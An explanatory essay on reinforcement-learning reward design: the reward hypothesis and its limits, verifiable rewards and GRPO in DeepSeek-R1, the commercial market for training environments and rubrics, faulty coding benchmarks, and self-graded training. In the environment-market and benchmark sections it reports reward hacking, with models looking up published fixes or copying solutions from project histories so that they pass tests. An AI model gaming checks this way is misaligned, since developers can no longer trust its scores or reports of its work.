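That work also limits what the agent can learn. One of AdA's hand-written tests requires the player to use one object as a tool to move another. People could do this but AdA couldn't, and its developers point out that the situation is extremely rare in XLand. Adding more tasks from the same generator would help only slowly. A person who noticed the gap could change the generator, but someone first had to write the test that revealed it.

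The PAIRED, XLand and AdA papers all relied on test tasks designed by hand. Generated test tasks can show that an agent handles tasks like those it trained on, but Stooke and colleagues found success on them hard to interpret, because it wasn't clear what each task demanded. Hand-designed tasks such as hide and seek are easier to interpret because people know why they would want an agent to do them.

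The language used to write goals also limits which goals an algorithm can generate. An XLand goal describes only the current state of the world. It can reward an agent for holding a sphere, but it can't require the agent to visit the other side of the room first unless the world keeps a record of the visit.

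## Whether every goal can be written as a reward, 2004 to 2026

Rewards are also a language for goals, and a much more flexible one than XLand's, since a designer can attach any number to any event. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that rewards can express every goal. His reward hypothesis, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) quote in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and a scalar is a single number.

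The hypothesis is only that a suitable reward exists, so it could be true even if designers often fail to find that reward, as many did in the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed. The right reward may also be too sparse to learn from. And the hypothesis is compatible with any source of reward, whether that is a programmer, a crowd of contractors or evolution. (Silver and Sutton's 2025 proposal that agents should get their rewards from experience is a separate claim.)

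### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a different claim. It suggests that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could arise from an agent trying to get as much reward as it can in a complicated environment. For example, a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are if it is to do this well. It doesn't need a separate reward for memory or deception. An agent can't get much reward in a complicated environment without many abilities, so an agent that does get a lot must have them. The paper also suggests that trial and error is the most general way for an agent to learn these abilities.

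"Reward Is Enough" draws its best evidence from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from a reward based only on whether it won or lost. AlphaZero discovered new openings and learned to play safe when it was ahead, although it was not rewarded for either. The same method worked in chess.

If "Reward is enough" is right, the choice of reward may hardly matter for producing intelligence. A squirrel that maximised its survival time would need much the same abilities as one that minimised hunger. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects might lead an agent to study tides, persuade people to help and set up a company.

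However, the argument shows only that an agent would need these abilities to get a lot of reward, not that a learning algorithm would find them. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticizes the paper for relying on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence, and calls the claim so vague as to be almost meaningless. AlphaZero is some evidence that learning can produce such abilities, but a game of Go always ends with a result to learn from, while an untrained agent in a richer world might never find the first pebble that would earn it a reward.

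What an intelligent agent does also depends heavily on its reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) compare the pebble collector to the superintelligent machine in a well-known thought experiment, which enslaves humanity to make paperclips. If almost any reward would make an agent good at persuading people, designers have more reason to be careful about what it will persuade those people to do. Silver and colleagues' other main example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which they suggest in a footnote a person could judge by occasional inspection.

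### One number for several goals

Vamplew and colleagues mainly object that a single number can't properly represent several competing goals. Silver and colleagues had said that a reward can be a weighted combination of objectives, but some good compromises are not optimal under any weights. Suppose a taxi can drive in three ways, which score as follows for speed and comfort.

| Driving style | Speed | Comfort | Total with weight $w$ on speed |
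|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | $4$ |

For any $w$, either the fast style or the gentle one scores at least 5, so the balanced style never scores highest, even though many passengers would prefer it.

The reply is that a reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The designer could add running totals for speed and comfort to the state, then give a reward at the end of the ride equal to the smaller total. The balanced style would then earn 4 and the others 0, and the reward would still be a single number.

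A reward can also account for an animal's changing needs. Vamplew and colleagues point out that food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry and water when it is thirsty, so the "exchange rate" between them keeps changing. But *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that a designer can include such changes in the state. The reward for Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty agent depended on its hunger and thirst.

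Strict priorities are harder to write as a reward. Suppose a designer wants the taxi never to accept even a slightly higher risk of a crash to save time. For a fixed list of driving styles, a large enough crash penalty ranks them correctly. But for any finite penalty, there is some risk so small that saving a minute outweighs it, so no single penalty works for every choice. Researchers call these priorities lexicographic, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives an axiomatic treatment of them.

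Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping rewards separate. The agent can learn in advance how to make different trade-offs, so it can adapt quickly if its owner's priorities change. When something goes wrong, people can see which goals the agent sacrificed for others. These reasons hold even if a suitable single reward exists. As Vamplew and colleagues say, describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't help anyone build a reward that produces squirrel-like behaviour.

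### A task that no Markov reward can express

A Markov reward function depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Most reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such rewards can express. They imagined a designer, Alice, who must use a reward to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. Alice's task can take one of three forms.

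1. A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. (In a looser version, the acceptable policies only have to beat all the others.)
2. A partial ordering of policies. Alice might call some policies great, some good and some bad, and leave the rest unranked.
3. A partial ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice could use this to ask Bob to reach a goal safely in under 30 steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under 20.

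The policies here are deterministic, meaning they never choose at random. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

A smaller case shows why. Suppose an agent starts in the first of two rooms. Each room has a red button and a blue button, and pressing either takes the agent to the other room. Alice wants it to always press the same colour, and doesn't care which. Let the rewards be $a$ for red and $b$ for blue in the first room, and $c$ for red and $d$ for blue in the second.

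| First room, second room | Acceptable? | Return from one round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | Yes | $a + \gamma c$ |
| Blue, blue | Yes | $b + \gamma d$ |
| Red, blue | No | $a + \gamma d$ |
| Blue, red | No | $b + \gamma c$ |

The agent repeats the round trip forever, which multiplies all four returns by the same constant. Leaving out that constant, the returns of the two acceptable policies add up to $a + b + \gamma(c + d)$, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. No choice of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ can therefore give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones, because that would make the first sum larger than the second.

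The problem disappears if the state records the first colour the agent pressed. Alice can then give a reward of 1 for every later press that matches it.

Abel and colleagues' other type of counterexample is less troubling. Alice might care what Bob would do in a state he never reaches, and no reward can distinguish two policies that differ only there. Bowling and colleagues reply that both policies lead to the same outcomes, so someone who cares about outcomes has no reason to prefer either.

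Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by generating random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share of sets that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose policies at random, so we can't infer from these results how often they will run into the problem.

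### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They define a goal as a person's preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because outcomes can be uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the person always likes the histories it produces at least as much as the other's.

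In the table, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are lotteries, $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means that they are equally good. The symbol $t$ stands for a single step, and $tA$ is $A$ with that step added at the start.

| Condition | In plain words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good | $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ |
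| Transitivity | Preferences don't go round in circles | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both lotteries doesn't change which is better | For $0 < p < 1$, $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$ |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some $p$ from 0 to 1 |
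| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding a step at the start multiplies the gap between two lotteries by a factor that depends only on that step | $\frac{1}{1+g}\,tA + \frac{g}{1+g}\,B \sim \frac{1}{1+g}\,tB + \frac{g}{1+g}\,A$, where $g = \gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1 |

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when some utility function $u$ gives better lotteries higher numbers, where a lottery's utility is the average utility of its histories.

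This is already enough for a reward of some kind. After a history $h$, the reward for a step $t$ can be the change in utility,

$$r(t; h) = u(ht) - u(h)$$

The changes add up to the utility of the whole history because the intermediate values cancel, as they did in the shaping theorem. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened, which may be more than the agent or the designer can remember.

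The fifth condition makes the reward Markov. Taking the utility of both sides and rearranging gives

$$u(tA) - \gamma(t)\,u(A) = u(tB) - \gamma(t)\,u(B)$$

The left side is therefore the same for every lottery $A$, so it depends only on the step $t$. Call it $r(t)$. For any history $h$,

$$u(th) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences can be represented this way if and only if they meet all five conditions.

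Alice's preferences between the two buttons violate the fifth condition. In the second room, she prefers the same color she pressed in the first. Adding a step at the start has reversed her preference, but multiplying a gap by a positive number can't change its sign.

### Goals that break the conditions

Some people can't say whether justice or mercy matters more, but don't think they matter equally either, so their preferences violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals that involve incomparable values.

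Limits on averages violate independence. Suppose a firm runs many identical hybrid vans, and the expected emissions per van must not exceed 1 unit a day. In petrol mode, a van makes 10 deliveries a day and emits 2 units. In battery mode, it makes 4 deliveries and emits nothing. The best policy within the limit is to choose each mode half the time, which averages 7 deliveries and 1 unit of emissions a day.

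No reward based on a van's own day can make this policy the only best one, because choosing at random earns the average of the two modes' rewards, which can't exceed the higher of them. A penalty of 3 per unit of emissions makes each mode worth 4, but then using petrol every day, which breaks the limit, is just as good as choosing at random. The firm prefers battery mode to petrol mode, but its preference reverses if battery mode replaces half of each option.

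Attitudes to risk can also be hard to express as a reward. Bowling and colleagues imagine an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. An agent that strongly dislikes variation should add the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A Markov reward can't express this preference unless the state includes the first number, which is easy to add here.

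Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. A modal task might require a robot always to keep open a route back to its charger, even if it never uses that route. They worked out exactly when a scalar Markov reward can express tasks in each class, and found that it cannot express most tasks in any of the three.

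Whether this refutes Sutton depends on what counts as a goal, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says. Bowling and colleagues exclude goals that break their conditions from their definition. A defender could add that laws usually limit actual emissions, and that a designer who can observe the whole fleet could penalise any total over the limit. But people do set limits on expected values, and they hold values they can't rank. If those are goals in the ordinary sense, the hypothesis is false as a claim about all goals, though it still covers a great many.

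### From existence to design

Abel and colleagues' paper includes a fast algorithm for finding a reward. Given a set of acceptable policies, it compares each one with policies that differ from it in a single action, and looks for rewards that make the acceptable one better. It either returns a suitable reward or determines that none exists. Abel and colleagues specified two very cautious policies for a small grid containing a fire, and an agent trained on the resulting reward learned one of them exactly. An ordinary reward for reaching the goal and avoiding the fire produced slightly different behaviour.

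To use the algorithm, Alice needs a full description of the environment and a list of the policies she would accept. Designers usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know the right policy, so they would have to do the hardest part of the work before using the algorithm. Abel and colleagues also proved that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will be used may therefore be unable to write the reward in advance. Bowling and colleagues also have an algorithm, but it requires preferences that already meet all five conditions. Neither algorithm solves the Reward Problem, because somebody still has to turn a loose idea of good behaviour into precise preferences.

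The results are more useful for finding out why a reward keeps failing. In the extended abstract of their paper, Abel and colleagues suggest using their algorithms to check whether the state leaves out something the task depends on. If it does, tuning the reward won't fix the problem, but adding one more fact to the state might, as with the first button.

The designer can also use more than one reward. For the two rooms, one reward could be −1 for red in the first room and −1 for blue in the second, and another could be −1 for blue in the first and −1 for red in the second. If Alice requires a total of at least −1 from each reward on every round trip, only the two acceptable policies pass. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some combination of rewards can pick out that set.

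In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare these and other languages for goals. They separate a goal's form from its meaning. The meaning of a reward is the ranking of policies it produces, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Two goals can mean nearly the same thing but differ in how easy they are to use. "Cook at home more" is easier to plan for than "eat out less", because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

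Temporal logic, one of the languages on their list, has words for "always", "eventually" and "until", so it can require an agent to visit the far side of a room before it picks up a sphere. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes replacing the reward function with explicit goals and constraints, partly because a single reward total makes it hard to see why an agent prefers one plan to another. With any of these languages, somebody still has to decide what the agent should do.

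## Automatic grading and the market for training environments, 2024 to 2026

People can often tell whether a particular answer is right even when they can't define good work in general. Verifiable rewards use automatic checks to do this, such as comparing a maths answer with a known solution or running tests on a repaired program. In the simplest version, a language model earns 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for anything else, without a reward model trained on human comparisons.

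By early 2026, Barber and Denain had interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI. They trace the current wave to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers and released in 2024.

### Eight attempts at one problem

In this kind of training, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares the results. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, that attempt gets an "advantage" of

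$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover all the attempts at that problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. The advantage is $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ for each success and $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$ for each failure. The table gives the same calculation for other results.

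| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large advantage. But if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is then also 0, so the version in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a tiny constant to keep the division stable. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem with a solve rate of 0% or 100%, although the attempts use as much computation as any others.

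More attempts help with hard problems. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 73% chance in 64.

GRPO replaces the usual critic with the group average. A critic for a language model is often about as large as the model itself, and it has to predict from a partial answer whether the finished answer will be correct, which is difficult when the model may later correct its own mistakes. GRPO instead uses the final grade and applies the same advantage to the whole answer. This is cruder, because training reinforces any false starts in a successful attempt along with the useful steps.

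### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from a model that had only learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. They skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates good answers, and called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Its reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward checked whether the final answer matched the reference answer, or whether a program passed its tests. The format reward checked whether the model had put its reasoning between fixed markers. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because they had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

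At each training step, the model attempted 32 problems 16 times each. Over 10,400 steps it made about 5.3 million attempts, all graded by rules. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems from the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often. The rules did not explicitly reward length or checking, so this is fairly good evidence that a crude reward can produce useful habits that nobody specified.

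Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve some AIME problems, which gave the algorithm successes to reinforce. Guo and colleagues say that its original training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some web pages in it included answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

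DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output was also unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the public model, DeepSeek-R1, human annotators rewrote samples of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A language model then rewrote more samples in the same way, and people checked the results. The researchers also added a reward for staying in one language. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable answers.

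They went back to reward models for helpfulness and safety, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

### Who wrote the questions

No person graded those millions of attempts, but somebody had to write most of the questions. DeepSeek's collection for reasoning included the following.

| Problems | Number | Automatic check |
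|---|---|---|
| Maths exams and competitions | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Programming competitions | 17,000 | Hidden tests |
| Bugs in real software | 8,000 | The project's tests |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 22,000 | The correct option |
| Logic puzzles, some computer-generated | 15,000 | The correct option or answer |

People wrote many of these tasks for other reasons, such as examining students or reporting a fault in a program. DeepSeek also needed to check answers automatically, so Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs, which were difficult to verify.

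Language models did some of the preparation. Guo and colleagues collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites that don't publish their tests. They had a model write programs that generate test cases, then used correct submissions to remove invalid cases and incorrect submissions to find the cases that caught mistakes. This saved a lot of work, but it required solutions already known to be right or wrong.

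To practise on real software, a model also needs an environment where it can open files and run programs. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) gives the example of SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that starts from 450,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers have proposed to shared code.

1. It selects accepted changes that come with a good description of the problem and with new or altered tests.
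2. A language model reads the project's files and writes instructions for installing the software.
3. The pipeline runs the tests before and after the original programmer's fix. It keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the fix, all the failing tests pass afterwards and no other test breaks.

The final set has 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original number. Another pipeline, SWE-smith, produces more tasks per project by inserting bugs into working code and keeping those that break an existing test. Both pipelines can build tasks without a person making each one, but they rely on existing software and tests.

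### What a task costs

Public code covers only some of what companies want models to do. Barber and Denain found growing demand for office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. A model can't practise on a company's real records, so suppliers build copies of the software. In a copy of Excel, for example, the task might be to make a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution.

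| What laboratories buy | Price reported to or cited by Barber and Denain |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

AdA's 25 billion generated tasks would have cost $5 trillion at $200 each. Office tasks, unlike AdA's, have to resemble real work.

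Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a supplier, that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computation for each task during training. A cheap task that doesn't work can therefore waste far more money in computation than it cost to buy.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This figure is widely quoted, but actual spending may have differed. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, gives a similar amount, roughly $1 billion a year for each leading laboratory, but for data annotation, which is a broader category. Both figures are much smaller than the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computation for research and development.

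Interviewees worried most about reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug might search the internet for the published fix, or look up the original programmer's solution in the project's later history. Builders have to try a task repeatedly, find such tricks and block them.

Quality was the bottleneck. One founder said that finding experts wasn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work was. Contractors may secretly use a language model to write tasks they are paid to write themselves, and many copied websites are too buggy to be useful. Several of the people interviewed sell environments, so they have some reason to stress the difficulty, but researchers who buy environments made much the same complaints.

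Tasks also have to match the model's ability. Several people wanted a solve rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so one founder wanted another person to solve any such task without seeing the answer. A laboratory might drop a task for harder ones once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

### Marking work that has no exact answer

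A good medical answer or slide presentation can take many forms, so a grader can't check it against a single correct answer. Suppliers instead sell rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. Suppose a parent asks about a toddler's fever. A rubric might give 5 points for describing the symptoms that need urgent care, 3 for asking how long the fever has lasted and 2 for a calm tone, and subtract 10 for suggesting an adult dose of medicine. An answer that meets the first two criteria but frightens the parent would get 8 out of 10.

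Once experts have written the rubric, a language model can apply it to any number of attempts. Partial credit also lets the algorithm compare attempts when each falls short in a different way.

*This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes how Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, tests models with questions based on cases from her own career. Sometimes a model gives an answer she wouldn't have thought of, and sometimes she finds its advice misleading or alarmist. She works through Mercor, a company that contracts with tens of thousands of experts, some of whom earn hundreds of dollars an hour. The experts write rubrics with other specialists in their field and use them to grade the models' answers.

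Kourabi and Patel reported that, as of January 2026, people still wrote most rubrics, although a few companies were trying to have models write them. Grading with a rubric is less reliable than checking a numerical answer. If the experts writing a rubric forget to penalise something dangerous, the model loses no points for it. A language model that does the marking can also be fooled, like the judges that accepted a lone colon as an answer.

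### The market in late 2026

Demand for this work grew quickly. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product manager at Scale AI, a large data supplier, said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), relays figures about Mercor that The Information took from a financial document. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $400 million for those six months. These figures include people who evaluate answers as well as people who build tasks. Riley (2026),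 in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reports that Mercor also bought Deeptune, a company that builds training environments, in July.

In November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk identified at least nine American suppliers that also sell to Chinese laboratories. One of them, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from Chinese customers, while Mercor got only 2% of its revenue from them in the second quarter. Forbes put the total for the six largest Chinese laboratories at about $500 million a year, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that this figure covers data services of all kinds and that there is no separate estimate for environments.

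According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories reportedly buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic partly because they can then assume that the products work. Suppliers also have good reason to sell a training environment, such as a copy of PowerPoint, widely and soon, because it costs almost nothing to sell again and loses value as models improve.

China has its own suppliers too. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) ("AI data companies on the rampage") reports that one of them, UniPat, was in talks to raise about $300 million less than a year after its founding. Records of how people use software can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, or very roughly $150 to $450. The laboratories have become more careful buyers. They now calculate the return on their spending, test whether a dataset improves a model, and blacklist suppliers whose data is very poor.

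It is hard to tell from outside how much of the building of training environments is now automated. Pipelines like SWE-rebench can produce thousands of coding tasks, and Kourabi and Patel expect the laboratories to use similar ones. Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch in August 2026, reported that the supplier Micro1 was moving towards automatically generated data, such as video descriptions written without human involvement. Its annualised revenue before paying contractors had grown from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. These examples do not show what share of the industry's work is automated, and suppliers may not be open about it. 硅星人Pro mentions rumours of experts putting their names to model-generated data.

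### When the tests are wrong

OpenAI has twice published checks of the quality of coding tasks. The checks covered benchmarks, which developers use to measure models, not tasks sold for training. But people build both kinds of task in much the same way, from real software projects and their tests.

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding problems, in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates and remove the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the 138 problems were chosen for being hard for models. Still, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%,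 were faulty even though three engineers had approved each one.

The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description. A programmer could fix the bug correctly, call the function something else and fail. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

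OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of all public tasks. Software engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of all public tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

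The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks by then, so if at least 27.4% were broken, the models must have passed some of the broken ones. An incomplete fix could pass a few of the tests, and models may have remembered or found the answers to other tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

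A faulty test used in training can do harm beyond producing a misleading score. Suppose two of eight attempts fix a bug correctly but fail the test because they use the wrong function name, while a poor fix is the only attempt that passes. GRPO would give the poor fix an advantage of 2.65 and each correct fix −0.38, making the correct fixes less likely.

If no attempt passes, the model learns nothing and the laboratory wastes the computation. This is much less harmful than training on a task with a weak test, and a laboratory can filter out tasks that a model never solves. A task with a weak test is harder to spot because its solve rate looks normal.

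Some suppliers may check their tasks more thoroughly than the makers of these benchmarks did, so the 30% error rate may not hold for the whole market. But the benchmarks were public, widely used and partly checked by experts, and it still took a large second review to find many of the faults.

### A free grade and a growing bill

Automatic grading has reduced the human work per attempt. If a task costs $1,000 and a model attempts it 640 times during training, each grade costs about $1.60. A doctor who earns $200 an hour and spends ten minutes on each answer would cost about $33 per grade. The laboratory can also reuse the task and grader to train its next model.

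The growth of companies like Mercor mostly reflects total effort, not effort per task. When an hour of an expert's work produces hundreds of grades, that hour is worth more to a laboratory, which may then buy more hours. Laboratories are also training models for many more kinds of work than before.

A better reason to doubt that the work can be done once and for all is that models use up their tasks as they improve. A hand-written reward for walking still works after the robot has learned to walk, but a model stops learning from a maths problem that it always solves. The replacements have to be harder, and fewer people can write or check them. Guo and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning needs hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computation, not large-scale human annotation. Laboratories are now paying experts for the first two.

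This demand could still fall if models start building the environments themselves. ChinaTalk suggests that a developer who waits long enough could simply have GPT-6 Astra make the slides, or even the environment for practising slide-making. A laboratory could go further and have the model in training write its own tasks, so that they get harder as the model improves.

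## Language models that set and grade their own tasks, 2025 to 2026

When a model writes its own exercises, something still has to mark its answers. Having the model mark them itself takes the fewest extra resources. In 2025 several groups tried this on maths questions written by people, without using the supplied answers.

### Voting on the answer

When a language model attempts the same maths question many times, its most common answer is usually more reliable than the answer from a single attempt. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward on this most common answer.

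1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answers and picks the most common one.
3. Each attempt with that answer earns 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
4. The algorithm trains the model on 32 of the attempts, comparing them with each other as DeepSeek did.

Researchers trained each model on the test's own questions, without the answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, it did almost as well as when they trained it on the correct answers. Its score on a test of graduate-level science fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

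At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and 16 attempts give the answer 12 twice and fourteen other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 12, so the two attempts that gave 12 are wrongly rewarded, but the other fourteen correctly earn 0, which makes 14 of the 16 rewards right.

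Even with that 92%, training can reinforce a wrong answer. In the example, the only two positive rewards are both wrong. The group-relative formula gives each attempt that answered 12 an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so the model learns to answer 12 more often.

Such mistakes may partly cancel out, which could explain the improvement. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the reward errors across a whole batch of questions have anything in common. If wrong votes on different questions change the model in unrelated ways, the effects of correctly marked questions can still add up.

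Some of the improvement may also have little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the problems on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale in MATH-500, and its answers averaged 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words) against a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% and averaged 624 tokens. It may have learned mainly to write less and state an answer. On the hardest problems it improved much less, from 22.3% to 39.2%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), also cites experiments in which even random rewards improved some models.

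### Rewarding certainty

Other researchers dropped the vote and rewarded the model for being confident. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. One method that Yang and colleagues describe, Intuitor, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

$$r^{\text{cert}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\frac{1/V}{\pi_t(v)}$$

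Here $T$ is the length of the answer, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\pi_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a reward of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

Rewarding certainty therefore helps only where the model tends to be confident when it is correct. Yang and colleagues report that some models improve early in this kind of training, then become overconfident, leave out the words that connect one step to the next, and reason worse. Models already trained to follow instructions often benefit less. Dai and colleagues' curiosity bonus instead rewards unlikely answers.

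### How self-grading collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on three collections of problems and tested it on others. At its best, the model scored about twice as high as before training, whichever collection they used. With two of the collections, it matched a model trained on the correct answers.

The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder than the first two. When trained on it, the model at first improved as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the score that the model trained on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The same collapse happened on one of the easier collections when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

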